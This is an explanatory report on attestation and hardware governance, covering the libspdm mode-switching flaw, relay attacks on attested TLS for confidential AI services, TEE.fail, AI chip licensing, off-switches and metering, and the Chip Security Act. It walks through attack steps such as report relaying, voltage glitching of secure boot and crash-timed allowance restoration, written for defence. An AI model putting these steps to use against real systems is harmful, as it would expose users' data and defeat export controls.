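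The affected versions of libspdm run from 1.0.0, released in December 2021, to 2.3.1, released in January 2023. NIST lists only versions before 2.3.1 as affected, but Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on 2.3.1 itself, and NIST also says that users of the 2.3 series may receive a patch in version 2.3.2.

The flaw received a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10. The score breakdown in OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), a public vulnerability database entry, assumes an attacker on the same local network or similarly close to the device. It rates the attack as easy to carry out and the potential damage as high.

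Cremers et al. and NIST disagree about whether the fault lay in the SPDM standard or only in the libspdm code. According to NIST's record, the specification does not contain the vulnerability and the comparison of session hashes should have failed, which would make the flaw an ordinary coding bug in libspdm. Cremers et al. say they checked the standard and it allowed the attack.

NIST's position has some merit, because the standard lists the messages that belong in a pre-shared-key transcript, and Eve's transcript lacks two of them. But version 1.2 did not set out an explicit state machine. According to the change log in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), version 1.3.0 clarified that both sides must make sure the messages in a transcript exist and are in the right order. DMTF also added a rule against switching modes. The old wording seems to have allowed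 the attack, which makes this an interaction failure in the design as well as a fault in the software.

### The repair and its proof

The repair was small. libspdm already had a true-or-false variable, `use_psk`, which mainly helped the requester choose a mode. Cremers and colleagues recommended that the responder check it too, accepting `PSK_FINISH` only when the variable is true and `FINISH` only when it is false. DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving their report. DMTF also changed version 1.3.0 of the standard to require a responder to check that a session began in the matching mode before accepting either message.

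Cremers and colleagues would have preferred the device to record the exact mode. The variable `use_psk` is false in both certificate mode and public-key mode, so it doesn't distinguish them.

They added the check to their model, and Tamarin proved four properties for the repaired protocol:

- The requester correctly identifies the responder.
- Measurements arrive as the responder sent them.
- Mutual authentication holds in all three modes.
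- The handshake keys stay secret.

The analysis has 42 lemmas, or statements proved separately. Thirteen state the security properties, 14 are intermediate results that guide the tool, and 15 confirm that the model can complete normal runs, since a protocol that never finishes could trivially satisfy many security properties. Each lemma took 3 to 20 minutes to prove on a computing cluster with 756 gigabytes of memory.

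The proof covers an attacker who controls the network and can obtain false certificates for honest devices, but cannot break the cryptography. To aid the analysis in Tamarin, Cremers and colleagues also labelled each mode's keys in their model, which the standard does not do. They justify this by pointing out that the transcripts already make the keys different.

The proof does not cover some risks. Manufacturers can define their own SPDM messages, and a badly designed one could undo most of the protocol's guarantees. To save memory, a device may keep certificates from different connections in one place. Cremers and colleagues warn that access to certificates from outside the current run could permit a variant of the attack between the certificate and pre-shared public key modes, because both kinds of credential use the same kind of identifier.

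### SPDM in 2025 and 2026

The 2024 proof covers version 1.2 with the repair, but not the features added in later versions. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), version 1.3 added event notifications and support for multiple keys, and version 1.4 added algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Version 1.4.0, which DMTF published in May 2025, keeps the rule against switching modes. DMTF published corrected editions of versions 1.2 and 1.3 that December. In March 2026, it announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted version 1.3.1 as ISO/IEC 25706:2026.

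Version 1.4.0 also describes a gap between attestation and pre-shared-key sessions. A requester can ask a device for signed measurements and then open a session with a pre-shared key. That session's transcript omits the signed messages, so it does not show that the same device signed the measurements and answered in the session. DMTF therefore advises requesters not to open a pre-shared-key session after receiving a signed response unless they have a cryptographic binding between the two. The standard does not specify how to create that binding.

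## Why can a genuine attestation report vouch for the wrong machine?

Customers of confidential cloud services face a problem like the one SPDM leaves open in pre-shared-key sessions. Suppose Alice wants to send medical records to an AI service running in a confidential virtual machine. Her software first uses TLS to confirm that the other end of the connection holds the private key for the service's name, and attestation to confirm that a genuine TEE is running the approved software.

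*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that TLS authentication gives no assurance about the integrity of the other side's software and hardware. Attestation describes a machine but does not show that Alice's connection ends there. If the TLS check is of Eve's computer and the attestation describes the real service, both checks can succeed while Eve reads the records.

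### Relaying a report

Knauth, Steiner and colleagues already warned in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) that a compromised machine could claim properties that belonged to another machine.

1. Alice connects to Eve's server and sends a nonce, asking for an attestation report.
2. Eve passes the nonce to the real service.
3. The real TEE signs a report that contains the nonce and a hash of its software. Eve passes the report to Alice.
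4. Alice finds the signature, nonce and hash correct, and sends her records to Eve.

Eve can forward the records to the real service and return its answer, so Alice notices nothing. Eve must also pass the TLS check, which she can do if she has stolen the service's certificate key or if the design accepts a certificate she made herself.

The nonce proves that the report is recent, but not who will receive Alice's data, so the report must also be tied to the connection. Most TEEs let the software inside them add a little data to a report before the hardware signs it. In RA-TLS, which Knauth and colleagues proposed, the TEE creates a TLS key pair and adds a fingerprint of the public key to the report. Alice then checks that the other side has signed the TLS handshake with the matching private key.

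This stops Eve only if she has no copy of that private key. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains that AMD's hardware signs the added data without interpreting it. The report therefore shows that software in the TEE supplied a certain public key, but not that the private key exists only there. A bug might leak the key, an operator might have supplied it from outside, or a faulty random number generator might have made it predictable. With a copy, Eve can ask the real TEE for a fresh report on the key and use the key to sign her own handshake with Alice.

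Cocos AI, a system for running AI work in TEEs, had this weakness on both AMD and Intel processors. According to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a copy of the public vulnerability record, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 bound their evidence to the key but not to the TLS channel.

### What Eve needs

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, worked out which resources are enough for such an attack. They call the outcome an endpoint-substitution relay. Eve succeeds if

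Accept ∧ Send ∧ Recover,

which means that Alice's software accepts the substitute endpoint, Alice sends a secret request, and Eve recovers it in readable form. Eve also relays the request to the real service so that Alice gets a normal answer. The analysis assumes that Eve can redirect Alice's traffic and use the real service like any customer, but cannot forge attestation evidence. It then considers three further resources.

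- **Service identity (T).** Eve can pass the identity check, usually because she has the private key for the service's certificate. If Alice accepts self-signed certificates, Eve can simply make one.
- **Protected environment (R).** Eve has access to a running TEE that Alice's attestation policy accepts. R₀ stands for an ordinary computer with no such status.
- **Receiving state (B).** Eve has a copy of the secret that lets the attested service receive data.

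Gu and colleagues' first proposition is

T ∧ R ⟹ successful relay.

For example, if Alice's policy accepts any genuine TEE regardless of its owner or software, Eve can rent one and run a program that sends her the data. She doesn't need any secrets from the real TEE. The proposition assumes that Eve's arrangement passes all of Alice's checks and lets Eve read the request, so a stricter policy can make R much harder to obtain.

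The second proposition is

T ∧ R₀ ∧ B ⟹ successful relay.

Here Eve uses an ordinary computer but has copied the secret that the report endorses. She also needs a report that still applies to that secret, which she can often get by asking the real service. Gu and colleagues present the two propositions as sufficient conditions, not as a complete list of ways to steal data.

The second path shows why a reusable key makes a weak binding. In many designs, the private key that identifies the service is also the key that the report endorses. Stealing it gives Eve both T and B, so the condition reduces to T ∧ R₀, which she can meet with the stolen key and any computer.

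Suppose instead that the report covers the server's contribution to the current key exchange. In TLS 1.3's Diffie–Hellman exchange, this is Y = gʸ, where y is a new secret the server generates for each connection. Even if Eve has the certificate key, the real TEE's report will not match if she sends Alice a Y of her own. If she forwards the real Y, the report matches, but she can't read what Alice sends because she doesn't know y. She would have to steal y, which is useful for only one connection.

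Gu and colleagues compared existing designs in this way, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba's Confidential MaaS, two commercial services that process AI requests in protected hardware.

| Design | Secret that Eve must copy | Does the service's certificate key supply it? | How long the binding applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-TLS with an ordinary certificate | TLS signing key | Yes | As long as the key is in use |
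| Confidential MaaS | Server's key-negotiation key | No | Until the next scheduled renewal |
| Private Cloud Compute | Server's request-decryption key | No | Until the next scheduled renewal |
| TLS+RA, a modified version of TLS | Secret y of the current connection | No | One connection |

They think a service should keep its certificate key separate from the secret that receives data, and limit how long any one binding stays valid. They do not argue that every service needs a new binding for each connection.

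### TLSLatch

TLS+RA binds evidence to the current connection, but it requires changes to TLS software. Gu and colleagues built TLSLatch to get the same kind of binding without them. A small program inside the confidential virtual machine watches for the server's Y and checks that it came from an active connection on that machine. It then requests a report containing

b = H(server role, group, Y),

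where H is a hash function and "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. The role label is a form of domain separation, since it prevents evidence about a server's share from passing as evidence about a client's.

On Alice's computer, another program lets her ClientHello through but holds back everything she sends after it. The program computes b from the Y in her own connection and compares the result with the report. If they match, it releases her data and stops intervening; otherwise, it discards the data.

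Gu and colleagues prove that a stolen certificate key alone does not let Eve carry out the copying attack. For a random secret of ℓ bits, her chance of success is at most 2^(−ℓ) plus a negligible amount, so she can do little better than guess. The proof assumes that the software in the virtual machine generates y properly and keeps it inside. It covers only full handshakes, and TLSLatch has to disable session resumption, which the triple handshake attack used to defeat channel binding.

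In tests on a server with a Hygon processor, TLSLatch added 3 to 6 milliseconds to a small request. The slowdown was greater under heavy load, because the hardware had to sign a report for every connection. With 64 requests in progress at once, the server completed about 271 a second. A batch mode that checks connections in groups raised this to 2,894, or 94 per cent of the speed of ordinary TLS. But in that mode, confirmation arrived more than four seconds after the oldest connection in a group, and by then Alice might already have sent her data to the wrong machine.

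### Before, during or after the handshake

Engineers also disagree about when a server should produce its report. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, compares the three possibilities.

A server that attests before the handshake can reuse one report for many connections, and TLS itself need not change. But the machine may have changed since the report was made, and the report may not identify the machine Alice has reached. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, analysed two designs that send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal called TLS-a. Both allowed an attacker to divert a client to a different server. If two servers run identical approved software, a client cannot use evidence about that software to tell them apart.

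Attestation during the handshake gives Alice a fresh report before the connection opens, with no separate exchange afterwards. Sardar and colleagues used ProVerif to test seven ways of binding such a report to the connection, using the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the ClientHello, the server's public key, or some combination of these. They found relay attacks on all seven. Gu and colleagues' analysis also suggests that these bindings are vulnerable, because none covers the server's fresh share Y. However, the attacks on bindings that include the public key require Eve to obtain the private key, which is difficult.

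SC Magazine UK lists Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, among the affected systems. According to *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively, but without formal methods. Contrast, another affected product, carried the attestation nonce in the TLS field for the server's name. Its developers later moved the nonce to the ALPN field, which servers are supposed to check to prevent the ALPACA attack.

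Alice and the server derive their handshake keys after the first two messages, before the server has proved its identity. They derive the keys for application data only after the server's Finished message, so a report sent during the handshake comes too early to cover them. Sardar sees the core problem as binding evidence to a server that has not yet authenticated itself.

A server that attests after the handshake can bind its report to a value derived from the completed connection, and it can attest again later if the connection stays open. Alice's software must wait to send her data until it has checked the first report. Google and Microsoft already use this approach. Sardar lists no known attacks on it, but that doesn't prove that none exist.

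One argument for attesting during the handshake is that it saves a trip across the network, but Markus Rudy's measurements with Contrast suggest that the saving often matters little. Setting up the connection and producing a report took about 140 milliseconds on an AMD processor and 1,020 milliseconds on an Intel one, while opening a network connection to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds. The extra trip would take longer over a long distance. TLSLatch was much faster, which shows that these times also depend heavily on the hardware and software.

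### The IETF drafts

The IETF has set up a working group on attestation and secure connections. Sardar describes it as the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. The charter also forbids changing TLS's existing messages or how it derives keys.

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose attesting during the handshake. In simplified form, the server's report must contain

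base = HKDF(0, "attestation base", hash of ClientHello and ServerHello)

binder = HKDF(base, "attestation", hash of the server's public key).

The ServerHello includes Y, so this binder covers the server's fresh share, unlike the seven bindings that failed. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this prevents a report made for one connection from being used in another. Sardar and colleagues reply that relays are still possible because the binder contains no secret shared by the two sides.

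The design's security depends largely on whether the TEE will sign a binder for a handshake it took no part in. If the TEE runs TLS itself and accepts no binders from outside, Eve faces the same difficulty as with TLSLatch, which also uses only public values. But the draft also allows the TLS software to run outside the TEE. The untrusted host then computes the session keys, so it could read Alice's data whatever the binder contains. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the binder guarantees only that the TEE has the server's identity key. The platform has to ensure that the TEE generated the key and never exported it, and that the TLS software does not leak session keys. They also say the design still needs formal validation, and they have not settled how a server should attest again on an open connection.

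A competing IETF draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, places attestation after the TLS handshake. It uses an existing standard that lets either side present another certificate on an open TLS connection, and it binds the evidence to that connection. The application, or a program in front of it, has to carry the extra messages and enforce the result.

The working group has not chosen between them. In October 2026, its document list, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, showed only one adopted draft, on use cases and security goals. Some developers have abandoned the older designs. Engineers withdrew their earlier handshake draft in July 2026, and in September the company Privasys moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake.

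### When one report depends on another

An AI service usually needs a GPU as well as a processor, and each produces its own attestation report. Alice needs to know that both reports come from the same server. The confidential virtual machine can check its GPU through SPDM, but Alice cannot see that exchange directly, so she has to trust that the attested software in the virtual machine carried it out.

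Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed what happens when that software is missing. They first used physical access to a server to extract a key that let them forge attestation reports for Intel's TDX. They then examined dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications under TDX. Because they had broken processor attestation, they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications, one of them an interface to a language model, without any TEE protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

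Eve did not have to forge the Nvidia report. In this deployment, the verifier's checks on it did not reveal that the GPU was in another computer, so the link between the GPU and the virtual machine seems to have depended on the processor's report. The attack does not show that Eve could substitute a GPU report while processor attestation still worked. With processor attestation working, the approved software would request the report from its own GPU.

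In a common-cause failure, one fault defeats several supposedly independent layers at once. Intel's two TEE technologies, TDX and SGX, are vulnerable to this because attestation for both depends on the same Intel-signed component, even though SGX protects only part of a program. With the extracted key, Chuang and colleagues could forge reports for either technology, so a verifier who demanded both would have gained little.

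BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, also relied on TDX to keep its secrets from the people operating the machines and to stop them from abusing users' transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. BuilderNet handles millions of dollars in value each month.

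Intel (2025) announced that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. This position makes sense when customers trust a data centre's operator to guard the machines. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. These networks rely on protection against physical attacks, which the hardware can lack while still meeting its specification.

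### Linking the reports

Composite attestation combines evidence about several components and checks that the evidence belongs together. For example, a virtual machine could include a hash of its GPU's report in its own report. That would prevent someone from swapping the GPU report afterwards, but it would not have stopped Chuang and colleagues, who could have put any hash they liked in a forged processor report.

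*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) attests both a protected program and the ordinary application that calls it. A second protected program measures the application, but a malicious application could try to pass off measurements from another computer as its own. To prevent this, PRA-TLS links the two pieces of evidence with a machine-specific key. The two protected programs can derive the same key only if they run on the same machine and are signed with the same developer's key, so the first program can use it to reject evidence from other machines. Sasaki and colleagues verified the protocol with Tamarin, assuming that the operating system's kernel remains uncompromised.

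Another approach is to prove who looks after a machine. An organisation could publish certificates for the servers in its guarded data centre, and customers could accept reports only from those servers. But *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that Eve could combine a genuine report from a computer in her own home with a valid published certificate for a server in the data centre.

TEE Anchor prevents this by putting the processor's unique identifier in the certificate. The verifier compares it with the identifier in the report or in the processor maker's certificate. The check works even if Eve has extracted the attestation key from her own processor, because the maker's certificate ties that key to that processor. It added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel and AMD each have an ownership scheme that covers only their own processors. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of organisations,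 instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations.

Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also protects against relays on attested TLS, because an attacker would need physical access to steal a TEE's private key. This argument leaves out keys that leak through software bugs, which Sardar and colleagues include. The scheme also depends on the organisation that issues the certificates, so it offers no protection if that organisation attacks its own machines. Its certificates identify the processor but not the GPUs installed beside it, so a verifier would need another way to tie a GPU's report to the server.

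## What would be layered on a governed AI chip?

Modern GPUs already offer attestation, and proposals for governing AI chips would add licensing and metering. One motive is to deter smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a smuggled chip that needs regular permission to run would soon be useless.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists components for building such mechanisms, including secure memory, clocks, meters, counters that can only increase, and tamper protection. Several mechanisms on one chip would probably share some of these components.

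### Licences in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of licensing that the manufacturer would add to existing chips through a firmware update, with no new hardware. The general idea of offline licensing comes from earlier work by Aarne, Kulp and others. It is called "offline" because the licence is a file that an owner can carry to a chip with no internet connection.

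A regulator signs the licence file, which names one chip, has its own licence number, and limits how many clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

1. At start-up, the chip performs secure boot, which checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware.
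2. The firmware looks for a stored licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip returns an error and refuses to compute.
4. If one passes, the firmware records its number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

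Clock cycles show roughly how long a chip has been running, not how much useful computation it has done. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and because this design only needs to switch chips on or off. Petrie therefore expects the design to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put into some chips in 2021, which had to tell one kind of work from another.

The design depends on two stored numbers that must never go down. One is the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. Without it, an owner could reinstall an older manufacturer-signed version that has no licensing. Many chips already prevent such rollbacks with a ratchet, a stored minimum that can only rise.

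The other is the highest licence number the chip has used. If an owner can copy the chip's memory and restore the copy later, old licences will work again. Signing the record does not help, because the old copy has a valid signature too. Petrie suggests keeping this number in spare fuses, tiny circuits that the chip can burn but not repair. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses left. If the chip had 100 fuses and burned one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to run for five years.

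A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a request containing a nonce each time it starts, and wait for a signed reply. In either version, the owner loses any unused allowance when the chip powers off, because preserving it would require rewritable memory that outsiders cannot alter.

Licensing would also rely on attestation. The regulator needs to know that an owner has installed the new firmware and advanced the ratchet, and Petrie would have the chip report this in a message signed with its private key. Before issuing more licences, the regulator could also demand signed evidence that the owner has used earlier ones, which would stop owners from stockpiling them. A report about the wrong machine could therefore mislead a regulator as well as a customer.

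The chip checks licences against the regulator's public key, which is stored in firmware that the manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could therefore replace the regulator's key or remove the licence check. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would protect against the theft of one regulator's key but not of the manufacturer's. A chip could also keep running a flawed firmware release until its ratchet moved past that release.

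### Thousands of switches on one chip

An attacker who defeats secure boot once can remove firmware licensing altogether. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a common method in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds.

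*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes making such attacks much harder by building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and has its own allowance of operations, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, which the owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that nonce. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's results become faulty.

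An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The chip needs regular permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

The random nonces remove the need to remember old licences. With 128-bit nonces, even after 36 trillion licences the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵. An attacker gains nothing by restoring old memory, but each block needs a new licence after every power cut.

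The factory builds the authoriser's public key into the circuit, so a firmware update cannot change it, and the block holds no secret for an attacker to extract. But if the matching private key leaks, anyone who obtains it can license every chip built with that public key. If the authoriser loses every copy of the private key, those chips stop working permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that a network failure does not halt a data centre.

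Because a block has no secret, it also cannot sign its nonce. The authoriser must learn which chip the nonce came from in some other way, such as through attestation. Petrie's design leaves open how authorisers decide whom to approve.

Each block would take fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers 40,000 tight once designers add defences against voltage attacks and leaks through power use or timing. Petrie also proposes mixing several kinds of block on one chip, some using different cryptography and some using none, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock them all.

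### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Both of these designs determine whether a chip may run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that can also prove what a chip has done. They would put the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions would pass through the guarantee processor on their way in or out.

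The guarantee processor could sign statements about the work it had observed. Processors on different chips could combine their records, so a developer could prove that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for large training runs.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs these statements. It could also burn enough fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The researchers would keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne think that visible signs of tampering would be enough to support statements about past work. A promise about future work needs the stronger response, because otherwise an owner could break the enclosure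 and ignore the promise.

Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner or a group of states might have the power to change the rules. The guarantee processor could also block the AI chip unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, for example every three months. Updates would keep security current, but whoever approved them would have a second way to stop the chip, alongside any licence. An update might also change who must approve later updates.

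Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions. Building them into new chips would be the most secure but slowest option. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing machines, such as a new component to connect a chip to the network, would be quicker, but attackers might be able to detach those parts more easily. Firmware and software changes would be quicker still, but they depend on the limited protections chips already have.

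Petrie and Aarne explicitly connect the layers in the firmware option. A regulator would renew a chip's licence only after auditors received evidence that its recent use complied with the rules. Licensing would then depend on the mechanisms that measure the chip's work and sign the measurements.

### Counting the computation

Ansari describes three ways to meter a chip. The first uses the allowances in Petrie's security blocks, and the second uses a guarantee processor. The third and cheapest adapts counters that chips already have. The H100 can count floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic of AI training), instructions, memory accesses and data sent between chips, and it can measure power use. A manufacturer could add logic that compares a count with the maximum in a licence.

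However, engineers designed these counters to help programmers debug code and improve performance, not to resist an owner who wants a lower reading, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers this the weakest option against a determined adversary, and suggests it for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow. Guarantee processors would suit international agreements, where the parties trust one another less.

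Petrie's 2024 paper proposes taking several measurements and checking that they agree. A mismatch would need a real penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence, or an attacker could keep trying.

The designs also count different things. Firmware licensing counts clock cycles, a security block counts the operations it controls, and rules on AI training usually refer to floating-point operations. A regulator who combined them would have to define how one unit relates to another.

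### What each layer needs from the others

The table compares the layers. Some entries in the last column are inferences from how the parts work, because the designs do not describe every dependency.

| Layer | What it promises | What it stores | Which key it uses | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A genuine chip is running the firmware named in the report | Device private key and firmware version | The chip's private key; the manufacturer keeps a record of the public key | Secure boot has kept out unsigned firmware, and the private key has never left the chip |
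| Firmware licensing | The chip computes only with an unused licence | Device identifier, highest licence number used, firmware ratchet and remaining allowance | The regulator's public key, inside firmware that the manufacturer signs | Metering counts every cycle, and attestation shows truthfully which firmware the owner installed |
| Embedded off-switches | Each block works only with recent permission | Nonce and remaining allowance | The authoriser's public key, built into the circuit | Attestation or another check shows which chip produced the nonces |
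| Guarantee processor | Signed statements about the chip's work are true, and the chip obeys the current rules | Private signing key, rules and records of use | Its own private key, and the public keys of those who approve updates | The enclosure erases secrets in time, and no data bypasses the processor |
| Existing counters | A running total of operations or data moved | Current totals | None | Firmware reports the totals unaltered, attestation signs them, and licensing supplies a limit |

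### What exists today

Chips already on sale have much of what firmware licensing needs. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie infers that the chip must have secure memory for its ratchet, though it is unclear how much of that memory is free. The H100 also has attestation and performance counters. But Nvidia built its security features for cloud customers who share machines, and Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that these features do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

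Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. Physical inspections, export controls and cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Location checks in software and governance tools that build on commercial attestation need engineering work but no fundamental research. On-chip metering, hardware-enforced licensing, embedded off-switches and guarantee processors are plausible but have no working prototype. Systems that would let a training run start only with the cryptographic approval of several parties are speculative.

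Petrie was more optimistic about firmware licensing, estimating three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version, but had no access to the chips' internal designs. For on-chip metering, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, followed by four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

Location checking is further along. In the design Ansari describes, a server sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method assumes that the signing key is still inside the chip.

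Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can help show where chips are. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses server data and communication delays. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify a country but not a building.

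### The Chip Security Act

US legislation has also focused on location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone somewhere they should not. It would not require licences to operate a chip or meters to count its computations.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill defines a "chip security mechanism" to include software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, and lists periodic inspections as an example. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism, and it could choose inspections and leave the chips unchanged. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection and that the deadlines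 are too long.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence partly supports Foster's account, though a tool that customers agree to run is easier to provide than one that must withstand smugglers.

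When members of Congress moved in July to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The Chip Security Act was still under consideration for the Senate's defence bill in November. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval congressional leaders needed, and they could release the full defence package within days. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, said that exported chips should carry a tag "so we can tell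 what country it goes to."

Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect.

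## Which failures could arise between licensing, attestation and metering?

Published designs and attacks on ordinary processors suggest several ways licensing, attestation and metering could interfere with one another. These failures are inferences. No one has found them in a product, and careful engineers might avoid them all. In most cases, the designs lack a rule that concerns two layers at once, so no single layer's specification would naturally contain it.

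### Allowance that comes back after a crash

Suppose a regulator issues a licence for 1,000 units of computation, and a chip running at full speed uses 100 units an hour. Three parts of the chip have separate specifications.

- The licence check lets the chip compute as long as some allowance remains.
- The meter subtracts every unit from the allowance and saves the result once an hour.
- After a crash, the recovery function restores the last saved state, provided that its signature is valid.

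The power fails 54 minutes after the third save.

| Time | Event | Units that should remain | Units in the last save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The licence takes effect | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3:00 | The meter makes its third hourly save | 700 | 700 |
| 3:54 | The power fails | 610 | 700 |
| Restart | Recovery restores the last save | 610 | 700 |

The chip has already done 390 units of work and can now do another 700, for a total of 1,090 under a licence for 1,000. Yet the meter counted every unit, recovery restored the newest genuine save, and the licence check found allowance remaining. An attestation report requested by the regulator would correctly show approved firmware and a valid state. None of the specifications limits the number of crashes, so they don't limit the total work either.

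They lack a rule that a restart must never increase the remaining allowance. Petrie's 2024 firmware licensing design avoids the problem because a chip loses its unused allowance whenever it powers off. This is safe but harsh, since an owner whose chip crashed in the first hour would lose more than 900 units. An engineer who added hourly saves to prevent this loss would make it possible for a restart to increase the allowance.

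O'Gara and colleagues warn designers to consider attackers who deliberately time power cuts. Saving the count after every unit would be accurate, but flash memory is slow to write and wears out. They suggest saving the count hourly and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for the chip to save its final count when the power fails.

Their other suggestion is to round up the count at each start. In the example, the chip would deduct 100 units, the most it can use between saves, and restart with 600. An honest owner whose chip crashed at random moments would lose an average of about 50 units per crash.

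The chip must also save the reduced figure before it computes anything. Otherwise, if it restarts with 600 units, runs for another 54 minutes and crashes again before the next save, the last saved figure is still 700. The deduction then sets the allowance back to 600, although only 520 units should remain.

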